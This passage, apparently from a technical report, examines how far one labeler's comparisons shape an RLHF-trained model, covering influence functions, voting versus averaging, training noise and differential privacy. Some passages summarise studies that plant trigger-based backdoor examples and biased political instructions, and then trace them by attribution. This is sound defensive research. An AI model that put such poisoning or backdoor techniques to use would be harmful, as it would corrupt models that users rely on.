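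A simpler method was better at finding helpful comparisons. It leaves out the Hessian and checks only whether the gradients of a training comparison and a test comparison point the same way. Removing the 30% of training comparisons that this method ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. If the curvature information in the Hessian helped as it should in theory, the full formula would have done at least as well.

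### Poor results on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tested. They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on data with known contents and checked whether the examples they expected got the highest influence scores. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and tried to trace the model's harmful answers to them. When half the data was harmful, the top-ranked example was a harmful one between 82.5% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and the approximation. When about 8% was harmful, this fell to between 0.1% and 21.2%. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, was right at least 96% of the time in every mixture.

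The paper gives three reasons for the failures, one of which is approximation error. To make the Hessian invertible, analysts add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping. Li and colleagues show that when the loss is flat in most directions, as they expect in large models, the constant dominates and the correction for curvature nearly vanishes. The calculation then does little more than compare gradients, which fits their finding that leaving out the Hessian made little difference.

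Another problem is that the derivation assumes training has reached a minimum. Fine-tuning may stop before reaching one, and it is hard to tell whether it did. In their experiments, the accuracy of the influence scores varied erratically as training went on.

The reason they consider most fundamental is that a change in parameters may not correspond to a change in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, whether the data was harmless or harmful, but the harmless data changed its rate of harmful answers by 0.24 percentage points and the harmful data changed it by 90.71 points.

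This is a strong argument against measuring influence by the distance the parameters move. It is a weaker argument against the full formula, which multiplies the shift in parameters by ∇f and so takes its direction into account. Two shifts of equal length can therefore have very different estimated effects. But the formula also assumes that behavior changes linearly, which is unlikely to hold for a jump of 90 points.

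### What the scores estimate

Bae and colleagues accept that influence functions are a poor match for retraining in neural networks, but they argue that the scores are accurate estimates of something else. They divide the mismatch into five parts:

- retraining from random starting values can lead to a different minimum than continuing from the finished model,
- damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the existing ones,
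- if training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer,
- the formula replaces a curve with a straight line,
- the computer only approximates the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch, and Bae and colleagues regard them as differences in the question being asked, not as errors. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. The scores instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function, which is the result of reducing an example's weight while penalizing changes in the model's other predictions and in its parameters. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, also interprets its scores as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a forecast of retraining.

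For a labeler, the score estimates how the finished model would shift if her labels counted for slightly less, not what model the developer would have ended up with if it had never hired her. The score is still a reasonable measure of how much the finished model depends on her work, but it would miss an early contribution that changed the course of training. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganizations inside a network for the same reason.

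Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence scores against models trained with and without selected data. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the test questions that only the model with the full data got right. For each question, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest scores. In their largest models, up to 86% of these sentences contained the pattern when it was a phrase like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself", which an ordinary keyword search found perfectly. For facts, the share was at most 35%.

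Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". An influential example therefore does not have to look like the behavior it affects, which weakens tests that count only the expected examples as correct. So a labeler who never saw a medical question could have influenced how the model answers one.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids the Hessian by differentiating backward through every training step. This gives the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight on the final model's behavior. They tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining with the same starting values and data order. For Google's two-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2B, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.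 For an image classifier, it was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the earlier methods.

This addresses much of the complaint about approximation error, but the developer must be able to reproduce the training run exactly, and may have to alter the training procedure so that small changes in the data have smooth effects. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that one such calculation takes about as much computation as training the model. Each calculation measures the effect of every example, and therefore every labeler, on one behavior.

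Choosing a better behavior to measure can also help. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier study, planted examples that taught an eight-billion-parameter model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. They searched for these examples with TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random selection scored about 0.1, TracIn scored 0.48 when they measured influence on the whole response and 0.87 when they measured it on the answer itself. Removing the top-ranked 10% of the data and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. Three other gradient methods never scored above 0.23, so measuring the right behavior helps only with a suitable method.

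### From comparisons to a labeler

The formula gives a score for each comparison, while a labeler may have supplied thousands. Because the estimated effects are linear, a labeler's score is simply the sum of the scores of her comparisons:

score of labeler = Σ (1/n) × ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_k(θ*),

where k runs over everything she labeled. As with data values, opposite effects cancel out. An analyst can add up scores for an annotation firm in the same way.

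Researchers already use sums like this to check their methods. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 training runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each on a random half of the data. It adds up the scores of the examples in each half and tests whether the totals rank the runs in the same order as their actual losses. Random halves are an easier case than one person's work, because a labeler's comparisons share her opinions and often her topics. Their combined effect is therefore more likely to exceed the sum of their scores, as in the earlier example, where ten labelers who preferred B left and the estimate fell a fifth short. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) studies this problem by comparing the linear estimate for a group with the group's full, nonlinear effect.

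The sum also requires a record of who supplied each comparison. An anonymous code is enough, as long as it stays the same across all of a person's work. Few public datasets include one, but *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used one that does, MultiPref. It has 227 annotators, with four judging each comparison, and contains 30,847 judgments excluding ties, or about 136 per annotator.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that judgments with annotator identifiers can show how much more one annotator favors long answers than another does, if enough of their work overlaps. The same judgments cannot show how biased the annotators are on average, because a preference they all share produces the same labels as a real difference in quality. An influence score could therefore show that a labeler makes the model wordier without showing that she is biased.

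Low scores are also ambiguous because redundant labels hide influence, as they do in any leave-one-out measure. Suppose a reward model has one adjustable number, a bonus for answers that tell the user to ask a pharmacist. Only Ana and Ben judge such answers, and each supplies ten labels favoring a bonus of 1. Training penalizes the squared distance between the bonus and 1 for each label, and adds a penalty, with the weight of one label, for the squared distance between the bonus and 0. The best bonus for m labels is then m/(m + 1).

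With both labelers, the bonus is 20/21, or 0.952. Without Ana it is 10/11, or 0.909, so her leave-one-out effect is 0.043, and Ben's is the same. Without either of them, the bonus is zero. The influence function gives each an even lower score of 0.023. Ana's score is low because Ben's labels have already brought the model so close to her view that it makes almost no error on her labels, which keeps her gradients small. His labels also add curvature, which reduces the estimated change in the bonus.

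Ana's and Ben's scores add up to 0.045, but removing both labelers would lower the bonus by 0.952, about 21 times as much. An analyst who knew that they worked alike could retrain without both of them, but individual scores don't show which people to remove together. Ana and Ben each have a much higher Shapley value, 0.476.

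## Does pooled feedback take a vote or an average?

Power indices depend on a cutoff, such as the 51 labels needed to settle the medical question, while influence functions assume that the model's behavior shifts slightly whenever a label's weight changes. Either can be accurate for the same 100 labels, depending on how the developer uses them.

### One set of labels, two ways of responding

Suppose firm A favors answering, firm B favors declining, and the developer fits a reward model to all 100 labels. If firm C favors answering, the labels split 51 to 49, and answering scores ln(51/49), or 0.04, higher than declining. If C favors declining, answering scores lower by the same amount. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to answer or decline, and β, which controls how hard training pushes toward high scores, is 1. The trained model then answers 51% of the time in the first case and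 49% in the second.

The developer can let the model choose its response at random with these probabilities (sampling), in which case Firm C's two labels change its chance of answering by two percentage points. If the developer instead makes the model always give its top-scored response, the same labels switch it from always declining to always answering, so C is pivotal.

| How the model responds | C's effect when A and B disagree | C's effect when A and B agree |
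|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 2 points | 2 points |
| Top-scored | 100 points | 0 points |

With sampling, reversing a firm's labels changes the chance of answering by that firm's share of the labels, which is 2 percentage points for C and 49 for A or B. This holds whatever the other firms do, so it doesn't matter how an analyst weights the other firms' possible choices. The Penrose-Banzhaf formula, applied to the chance of answering, therefore gives C a value of 0.02 instead of 1/2. The Shapley-Shubik formula also gives 0.02.

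If A and B conflict on one question in ten, C decides 10% of a top-scored model's responses, all on those questions. C decides 2% of a sampled model's responses, spread over all questions.

### How training creates a cutoff

Most real models probably fall between these extremes. If s is the share of labels that favor answering, the formulas for fitting scores and training on them combine into

odds of answering = starting odds × (s / (1 − s))^β.

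With even starting odds and β at 10, the model answers 60% of the time if C favors answering and 40% of the time if C doesn't, so C's two labels change that rate by 20 percentage points. With β at 100, they change it by 96 points.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the same 51-to-49 split to show that training without the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point makes the model give the majority's answer every time. The model matches the labelers' shares only if β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give every valid response, a condition Xiao, Li and colleagues consider practically impossible for a language model. If the model starts with a 90% chance of answering and β is 1, C's labels change the trained model's chance of answering by only 0.7 percentage points.

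Xiao and colleagues checked this on a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 by generating pairs of responses and comparing how likely the starting model was to give each one. The model usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because a response's probability shrinks with every added word. The reward model's preferences were much less extreme. Replacing the usual penalty with one that encourages varied responses cut the gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match. Even a developer who wants a pure average will therefore find it hard to achieve.

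The starting odds can also move the cutoff. Suppose the model starts out favoring declining by 9 to 1, β is 10, and the developer always uses the more probable response. The model then needs 56 labels in favor of answering instead of 51. Firms A and B can still reach 56 together, but neither can reach it with only C, so C has no power. An analyst who assumed a quota of 51 would be applying the index to the wrong rule.

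A developer can also create a cutoff before training by replacing the labels with the majority label. The reward model then receives only "answer" or only "decline", and even a model that samples its responses will follow the majority nearly every time. Firm C is pivotal again, even though the finished model still picks its responses in the same way.

### When training gives a weighted average

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work out conditions under which pooled training amounts to averaging the preferences of the people who supplied the labels. They describe each response by a list of features, such as how detailed or cautious it is. They assume that how much a person likes a response is a weighted sum of its features (a linear utility), and that people differ only in their weights.

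For a model that chooses between two responses to each question, the impact vector is

ψ = average over questions of (P − 1/2) × α,

where P is the chance that the model picks the first response and α lists how much more of each feature that response has than the other. The vector measures how much more of each feature people get from the model than from a coin flip. Suppose there is only one question, and answering it gives one more unit of detail and one less unit of caution than declining. A model that answers 51% of the time has an impact of +0.01 on detail and −0.01 on caution. Someone who gives detail a weight of 3 and caution a weight of 1 is better off by 0.02 than with a coin flip, and someone with the opposite weights is worse off by 0.02.

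Let λ_i be person i's share of the labels and ψ_i the impact of a model trained on that person's labels alone. The impact of the pooled model is then

ψ = Σ λ_i × ψ_i.

Leaving person i out therefore changes the impact by λ_i × (ψ_i − the impact of everyone else's model). If InstructGPT's 40 labelers had supplied equal shares under these conditions, each would have moved the model 2.5% of the way from the other 39 labelers' model toward their own.

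The result needs several conditions:

- the questions in training are distributed like the questions the model later receives,
- each person supplies the same share of the labels on every question,
- labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with linear utilities,
- training reaches its best fit, and the model samples its responses.

The result also leaves out the penalty for moving away from a starting model. This penalty can change a person's effect considerably, as the example with 90% starting odds shows.

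Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the pooled model has the same impact as a lottery. For each question, the lottery picks a labeler at random, weighted by how many labels each supplied on that question, and gives the response that labeler would choose. In the three-firm case, the lottery picks C's view 2% of the time, whether or not A and B agree.

This equivalence holds for the total over all questions, but it can fail on a single question because the model uses the same fitted weights for every question. Halpern and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every labeler prefers one response to another, but a reward model with linear scores ranks the two in the opposite order. Neither a vote on those two responses nor an average of the labels could produce that ranking.

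### What one person can bring about

A person's option set contains every impact they could produce by changing their own labels while everyone else's stay fixed. Under the averaging formula, everyone who supplies labels, not only pivotal voters, has a range of possible impacts, and its size is proportional to their share of the labels.

Labelers can use this range to exaggerate. Suppose a labeler mildly prefers answering and would choose it 60% of the time, which is 10 points above an even split. Choosing it every time puts the labeler 50 points above, with five times the influence on the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under the averaging formula, a stronger report always helps the person who makes it. Two people who give the same number of labels can therefore have very different influence if one is more consistent. The incentive to exaggerate disappears when everyone already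 chooses their preferred response every time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their framework to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations (using data from *WeBuildAI*), trolley problems and language model responses. They fitted each person's weights and calculated the effects of combining those weights in different ways. They did not train a language model on the results.

In the language model data, from 2,387 labelers, both pooled training and the rule that maximized total welfare left some people worse off than a coin flip would. A lottery that gave everyone an equal chance lost from 15.7% of the maximum total welfare in the kidney data to 41.8% in the trolley problem data. Reaching the maximum requires always choosing the response with the higher total utility, so a developer who cares about total welfare has a reason to avoid sampling.

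The researchers also tried guaranteeing that nobody's welfare would fall below a floor. The few people the floor protected then accounted for almost all of the effects that participants had on one another. The floor is a cutoff too, and it concentrated influence much as a quota can.

Even when the formula holds exactly, an analyst has to estimate each person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's comparisons into random halves and used each half to calculate how including one person affects another's welfare. The two sets of results correlated at 0.90 for kidneys, where each person had made hundreds of comparisons. With 45 to 69 comparisons per person, the correlations were 0.46 for food donations, 0.39 for language model responses and 0.08 for trolley problems. A few dozen comparisons from a labeler may be too few to show whom their participation helped.

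### More than two possible responses

With three or more responses, even a model that always gives the top-scored one may not follow the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the comparison. They prove that when there is hidden context, pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, which here is the share of comparisons a response wins, averaged over the alternatives.

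The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, because otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response with the highest actual win rate gets the highest score.

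Suppose the developer in the three-firm case adds a third response, referring the patient to a pharmacist. Firm A ranks answering first, then referring, then declining. Firm B ranks referring first, then declining, then answering. Firm C agrees with one of them.

| Response | Borda score if C agrees with A | Borda score if C agrees with B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Refer | 0.745 | 0.755 |
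| Decline | 0.245 | 0.255 |

Referring comes first whichever side C takes, so C is no longer pivotal. But if C agrees with A, a majority of 51 to 49 prefers answering to each of the other responses. If the developer takes a majority verdict on each pair before fitting the scores, the ranking depends on how many pairs each response wins, and C decides between answering and referring. Whoever chooses which responses to compare, and whether to take majority verdicts first, can therefore change who is pivotal without changing anyone's opinion.

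Labelers can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If C agrees with A, firm A can falsely rank referring last. The scores become 0.51 for answering, 0.50 for referring and 0.49 for declining, so A's preferred response comes first. Referring would have stayed first if A's honest labels had been removed, so a leave-one-out test would have shown no effect on the top response, even though A could change it by misreporting.

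A Borda count averages people's choices, not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% each gain ten. Including the information raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training discourages the chatbot from including it.

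Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real comparisons, half of which labelers had judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness half, 3.7% after the harmlessness half and 25.1% after both. The pooled rate looks close to an average, although the reward model scored one response above the other on each prompt. Even with a cutoff on every question, the overall rate can change gradually if the questions reach their cutoffs at different points.

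### Making the composition explicit

In ordinary training, the mix of labelers is a by-product of hiring. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposed letting the developer choose the mix. Its system predicts how each labeler in a dataset would rate a new comment for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 4. The developer specifies a jury of 12 by characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation. The system draws many juries that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings within each one. It classifies the comment as toxic if the median of those averages is above 1.

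The design combines an average with a vote. Changing one juror's rating can move a jury's average by at most a third of a point, so it can reverse the decision only when the average is already close to 1. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse a decision. Suppose six seats go to a group with a predicted rating of 0.8 and six to a group with 1.1. The average is 0.95, and three seats would have to move from the first group to the second for it to exceed 1. This search measures how close a decision is in seats and requires no retraining.

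Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 labelers. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one prediction per comment. They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed 16 of the designs. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original dataset. Using them changed 14% of classifications.

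The 14% is measured against a standard classifier, so some of the changes may come from predicting each labeler separately rather than from the jury's makeup. It also reflects a change to the whole jury, and a single labeler would usually matter far less because the system draws many juries from a large pool.

### Choosing a measure and testing a model

For a model that samples with β near 1, the leave-one-out effect on its probabilities is a sensible measure, and influence functions can approximate it. A power index would put firm C's effect at 25 times its actual size. For a model that always gives its top-scored response, the analyst also needs to know how close the result was. An influence function can still estimate how far someone's labels move the score. Reversing C's labels moves the score by 0.08, more than the margin of 0.04, so C is pivotal. If the analyst doesn't yet know how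 the others will judge, empirical decisiveness is the better guide.

A developer could test which description fits a real model by varying the labels on a contested question. It would train copies with 30%, 40%, 45%, 55%, 60% and 70% of the labels in favor of answering, keep everything else the same, and record how often each copy answers under the settings that users get. The answer rate should rise in step with the share of labels if training averages, or jump from near 0% to near 100% at some cutoff, which may not be at half, if it takes a vote. With even starting odds and sampled responses, the slope at an even split equals β. A slope of 10 would mean that each extra percentage point of labels near that split moves the answer rate by about ten points.

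The test should cover many questions, because a model may average on one and jump on another. It would be much easier to run for firm A than for firm C, because averaging predicts only a two-point effect for C. Even with 10,000 responses from each of two models, the difference between their answer rates has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Two copies of a model trained on identical labels could also easily differ by more than two points.

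## Can one person's effect be told apart from training randomness?

Suppose again that firms A and C favor answering the medical question, firm B favors declining, and the model samples its responses with β at 1 and even starting odds. It should then answer 51% of the time, or 50% without firm C's two labels. But training is partly random, so two runs on the same labels might give answer rates of 43% and 58%. Training can therefore produce a range of possible models, with or without firm C's labels.

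Suppose the answer rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of ten points, and an analyst trains one model with firm C's labels and one without. About 47% of the time, the model trained with the labels will answer less often, even though the labels raise the average answer rate. An influence score computed from a single trained model can mislead in the same way, because all its inputs come from that one run.

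Training runs can differ greatly even with identical settings. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports three such runs, each using reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. The studied behavior appeared every time, but its strength over 20 test prompts was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. The clues to its origin also differed. With each output's fluency controlled for, the size of an output's gradient identified the relevant outputs in one run, its direction did so in another, and both did in the third.

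The results of actual retraining also depend on the random seed, as estimated scores do. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes an experiment on image generators in which researchers removed one cluster of training images at a time, retrained the model, and identified the cluster that mattered most to each generated image. When only the random seed changed, retraining identified the same cluster 25% of the time, compared with 8.33% by chance.

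*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) found that random starting values and the makeup of training batches often outweigh a single example's influence. The paper recommends trusting a score only when the link between a training example and a test example is consistent across training runs. Such pairs were rare in its experiments. Data Banzhaf's safety margin makes rankings steadier under this kind of noise, but it doesn't make the effects being ranked any larger.

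### Influence as a test between two sets of runs

In a small experiment in *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a simple neural network on the same images of handwritten digits in two orders, which differed only in that the first two images of one digit were swapped. An image got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. A labeler's score could likewise depend on where the shuffle put her comparisons.

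Panda and colleagues instead define influence by how well a statistical test can tell runs with the data from runs without it. For example, a coin flip might decide whether a labeler's comparisons go into training, and an analyst would then guess the result from the finished model's behavior. The analyst can wrongly conclude either that the comparisons were left out or that they were used. Reducing one error usually increases the other, and the labeler's influence is the curve that describes this trade-off.

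If the behavior follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both cases, the whole curve depends on one number, μ, which is the signed difference between the two averages in standard deviations. For firm C, μ is one point divided by a standard deviation of ten points, or 0.1. An analyst who sees one model and makes the best possible guess about whether it was trained on firm C's labels will be right 52% of the time.

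The average effect alone can be a poor guide to which data matter more. Panda and colleagues imagine a developer who suspects that two training examples are harmful. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%. Removing the second raises it by 1%, but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. If the developer will retrain only once, they should remove the first, since removing the second will probably achieve nothing. If they will train 20 models and keep the best one, they should remove the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will show the larger gain.

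They argue that this ambiguity largely disappears in practice. Training consists of many small, similar steps, and their combined trade-off curve approaches the one for two normal distributions, much as a sum of many random numbers approaches a normal distribution. Influence grows at most with the square root of the number of steps, so a μ of 0.01 per step gives a total μ of at most 1 after 10,000 steps. But a behavior with only two possible results, such as always answering or always declining, does not follow a normal curve, so a single number may describe it less well.

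Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, but the f-INE method estimates it from one. At many points during training, it measures how closely the gradient of a batch of data matches the gradient of a test question, with and without the data of interest, and compares the two sets of results.

To test the method on a language model, the researchers added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to a public training set, and did the same for abortion. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the altered data increased negative responses by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. The researchers ranked all training examples by influence. The top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS, an existing method that averages gradient similarities. Across three training runs, f-INE scores also varied 64% less relative to their size.

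One subtly biased story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with f-INE but 0.04 with LESS. Its similarity to the test questions was unremarkable on average but unusually high at a few points in training.

These results are encouraging for finding planted data, but the 50 instructions all pushed the model in the same direction and clearly changed it, and a typical labeler's work may do neither. A score can also be stable across runs and still be wrong. On a simpler task, finding mislabeled digits, f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn.

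### What influence functions estimate when training is random

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of models. Removing a training example changes that distribution but may not change the average. In a small curve-fitting task, removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Removing a different example moved the average most.

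A labeler could change how much models vary between training runs without changing their average behavior. Suppose that with her labels, every run produces a model that answers a certain medical question half the time. Without them, half the runs produce a model that always answers and half produce one that always declines. The average answer rate is 50% either way, so her influence would be zero on a measure based on averages, but anyone using one of these models would notice the difference.

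The usual account of what influence functions estimate assumes that training finds a single lowest point of the loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove without this assumption that influence functions also approximate the result of differentiating through every training step, as MAGIC does. The proof still needs other conditions, including long training with shrinking steps and a run that settles at a local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at nearby points. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training.

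Under these conditions, an analyst can take a trained model, shift its parameters by the example's estimated influence on that model, and treat the result as one approximate draw from the distribution of models that training without the example would produce. Repeating this for many trained models estimates the whole distribution. It does not predict the result of any particular rerun, because each rerun is a new random draw.

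Influence functions have a poor record at predicting the results of leave-one-out retraining, but randomness in training may partly explain this. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy" because removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of training outcomes so little that it takes many runs to see the change.

### How many runs it takes

Let d be the shift in a behavior caused by one person's data, in units of its run-to-run standard deviation. With n runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) in the same units. To detect the shift with 80% power at the 5% level (finding a real shift of this size four times out of five, and raising a false alarm one time in 20 when there is none), an analyst needs

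n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Shift in standard deviations | Runs with the data (and as many without) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

Detecting firm C's effect would therefore take about 3,140 training runs in all. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed, so a labeler who supplied one label instead of two would be much harder to study. With 20 runs of each kind, a developer can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

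An analyst can reduce the number of training runs needed by using the same random seeds with and without the person's data. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, about 157 pairs are enough to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. This reduction depends on runs with the same seed staying similar after a small change in the data, which the analyst would have to check.

Another option is to train each model on data from a random half of the labelers, as in estimating Banzhaf values, so that every run helps measure every labeler's effect. Differences in which other labelers are included then add to the noise. If an analyst tests 40 labelers at the 5% level and none of them has an effect, about two will still appear to have one.

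### Validating attribution methods by retraining

Training randomness also makes it hard to judge whether an attribution method works. The standard check is to train models on many random subsets of the data and compare their behavior with the method's predictions. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) identifies three sources of error in this check: randomness in the retrained models, randomness in the attribution scores, and the limited number of subsets.

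They trained about 28,000 models to study these errors. For an image classifier, they used 300 random halves of the training data with 40 random seeds each. For BERT, an early Google language model, and GPT-2, they used 400 halves with 20 seeds each. They then compared the variance between seeds with the variance between subsets, after removing the noise from the latter. This noise-to-signal ratio, λ, limits the score that even a perfect method can get:

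measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R),

where R is the number of runs averaged for each subset.

| Model | λ (median) | Perfect method's score, 1 run per subset | Perfect method's score, 5 runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

An analyst can estimate the size of the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, instead of averaging it away. Vary and colleagues used this approach to match the accuracy of the usual five-run check with two to five times fewer retrainings. A separate correction for the number of subsets reduced the error to 3.2% with only four subsets of the image data, measured against the result for all 300. They could also predict how well the average of many attribution scores would perform, often from two of them.

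The GPT-2 results suggest that attribution methods fall short partly for reasons other than training noise. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used for their 52-billion-parameter model, scored 0.464 with five runs per subset. Correcting for training noise would raise this only to about 0.48, so most of the gap between EK-FAC and a perfect score must have other causes.

Removing a random half of the data is also a much bigger change than removing one person. As a rough estimate, if the effects of all the examples add up and are unrelated to one another, removing one of N equal contributors typically changes the behavior by 2/√N times its standard deviation across random halves. At GPT-2's noise level, removing one of 40 contributors would shift the behavior by about half its run-to-run standard deviation, which an analyst could detect with about 60 runs that include the contributor's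 data and 60 that don't. Removing one of 1,000 would shift it by about a tenth of that standard deviation, and detecting this would take roughly 1,500 runs of each kind. Real labelers may well have larger effects, because each labeler's comparisons tend to push in the same direction.

### A guaranteed ceiling on influence

A developer can also limit one person's influence in advance instead of measuring it afterward. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee, intended to protect personal data, that a model would probably have turned out much the same without any one record. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any possible outcome of training,

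P(outcome with one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome with the other) + δ.

The outcome could be the trained model declining the medical question. The parameter ε sets how much one record can matter, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. If each record contains everything one person supplied, the guarantee applies to each person.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is small enough to ignore. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, an outcome that occurs in half of all training runs without a person's data must occur in between about 45% and 55% of runs with it.

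| Person-level ε | Possible range for an outcome that occurs half the time without the person |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% to 55% |
| 1 | 18% to 82% |
| 2 | 7% to 93% |
| 8 | 0.02% to 99.98% |

This is an upper bound that covers every possible person and dataset, so most people's actual influence may be far lower. Panda and colleagues base f-INE on the same mathematics, but they apply it to the specific dataset being studied and also track the direction of the effect.

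The usual private training method shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the total. The shortening limits each example's influence, and the noise hides much of what remains. A developer who wants to protect only the labelers' comparisons can apply this method to the reward model alone and then use the protected reward model in later training, as Cho and Sun (2026) do in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*. They prove that privacy adds a term to the usual statistical error.

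An alternative is to randomize the labels. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a version that keeps each label with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise reverses it. When ε is 0.1, the probability of keeping a label is 52.5%. If 100 labelers all prefer answer A, the developer will receive, on average, 52.5 labels for A and 47.5 for B. The average margin for A falls from 100 labels to 5, so each label has 5% of its original effect on that margin.

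### One label or one person

Many differential privacy guarantees cover a single example, not a person. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, calls this *event-level privacy*, where the unit protected is one event, such as a transaction or a row. According to *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), people who contribute more records get weaker protection under such guarantees. In the simplest case, the limits add up, so someone who supplies 5,000 comparisons with an ε of 0.1 each has a combined ε of 500, which is too high to be a useful limit.

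Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, has a guarantee of this kind. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text). A document can appear up to seven times in the training data, and each copy of a sequence counts separately. The guarantee therefore sets only a weak limit on the combined influence of someone who wrote hundreds of web pages. Even this level of privacy reduced the model's abilities to roughly those of ordinary models from five years earlier, although the researchers detected no memorized training text.

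Person-level guarantees are harder. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that randomizing labels works badly here because each person's ε must be divided among all their labels. With 50 labels and a total ε of 3, each label keeps its original value only 51.5% of the time. Their own method averages each person's gradients before adding noise, which requires less noise for the same protection.

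They tested it on summaries of online posts, with 1,800 simulated contributors who each supplied 50 comparisons. GPT-4 then judged the trained model's summaries against those the model produced before it received any feedback. With ε at 3, a two-billion-parameter model trained with their method won only 39% of the time, so the feedback seems to have done more harm than good. With ε at 8, it won 63% of the time, but an ε of 8 allows one person to turn a 50% chance into near certainty. In this experiment, a guarantee loose enough for the feedback to help was too loose to meaningfully limit one person's influence.

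### Privacy against voice

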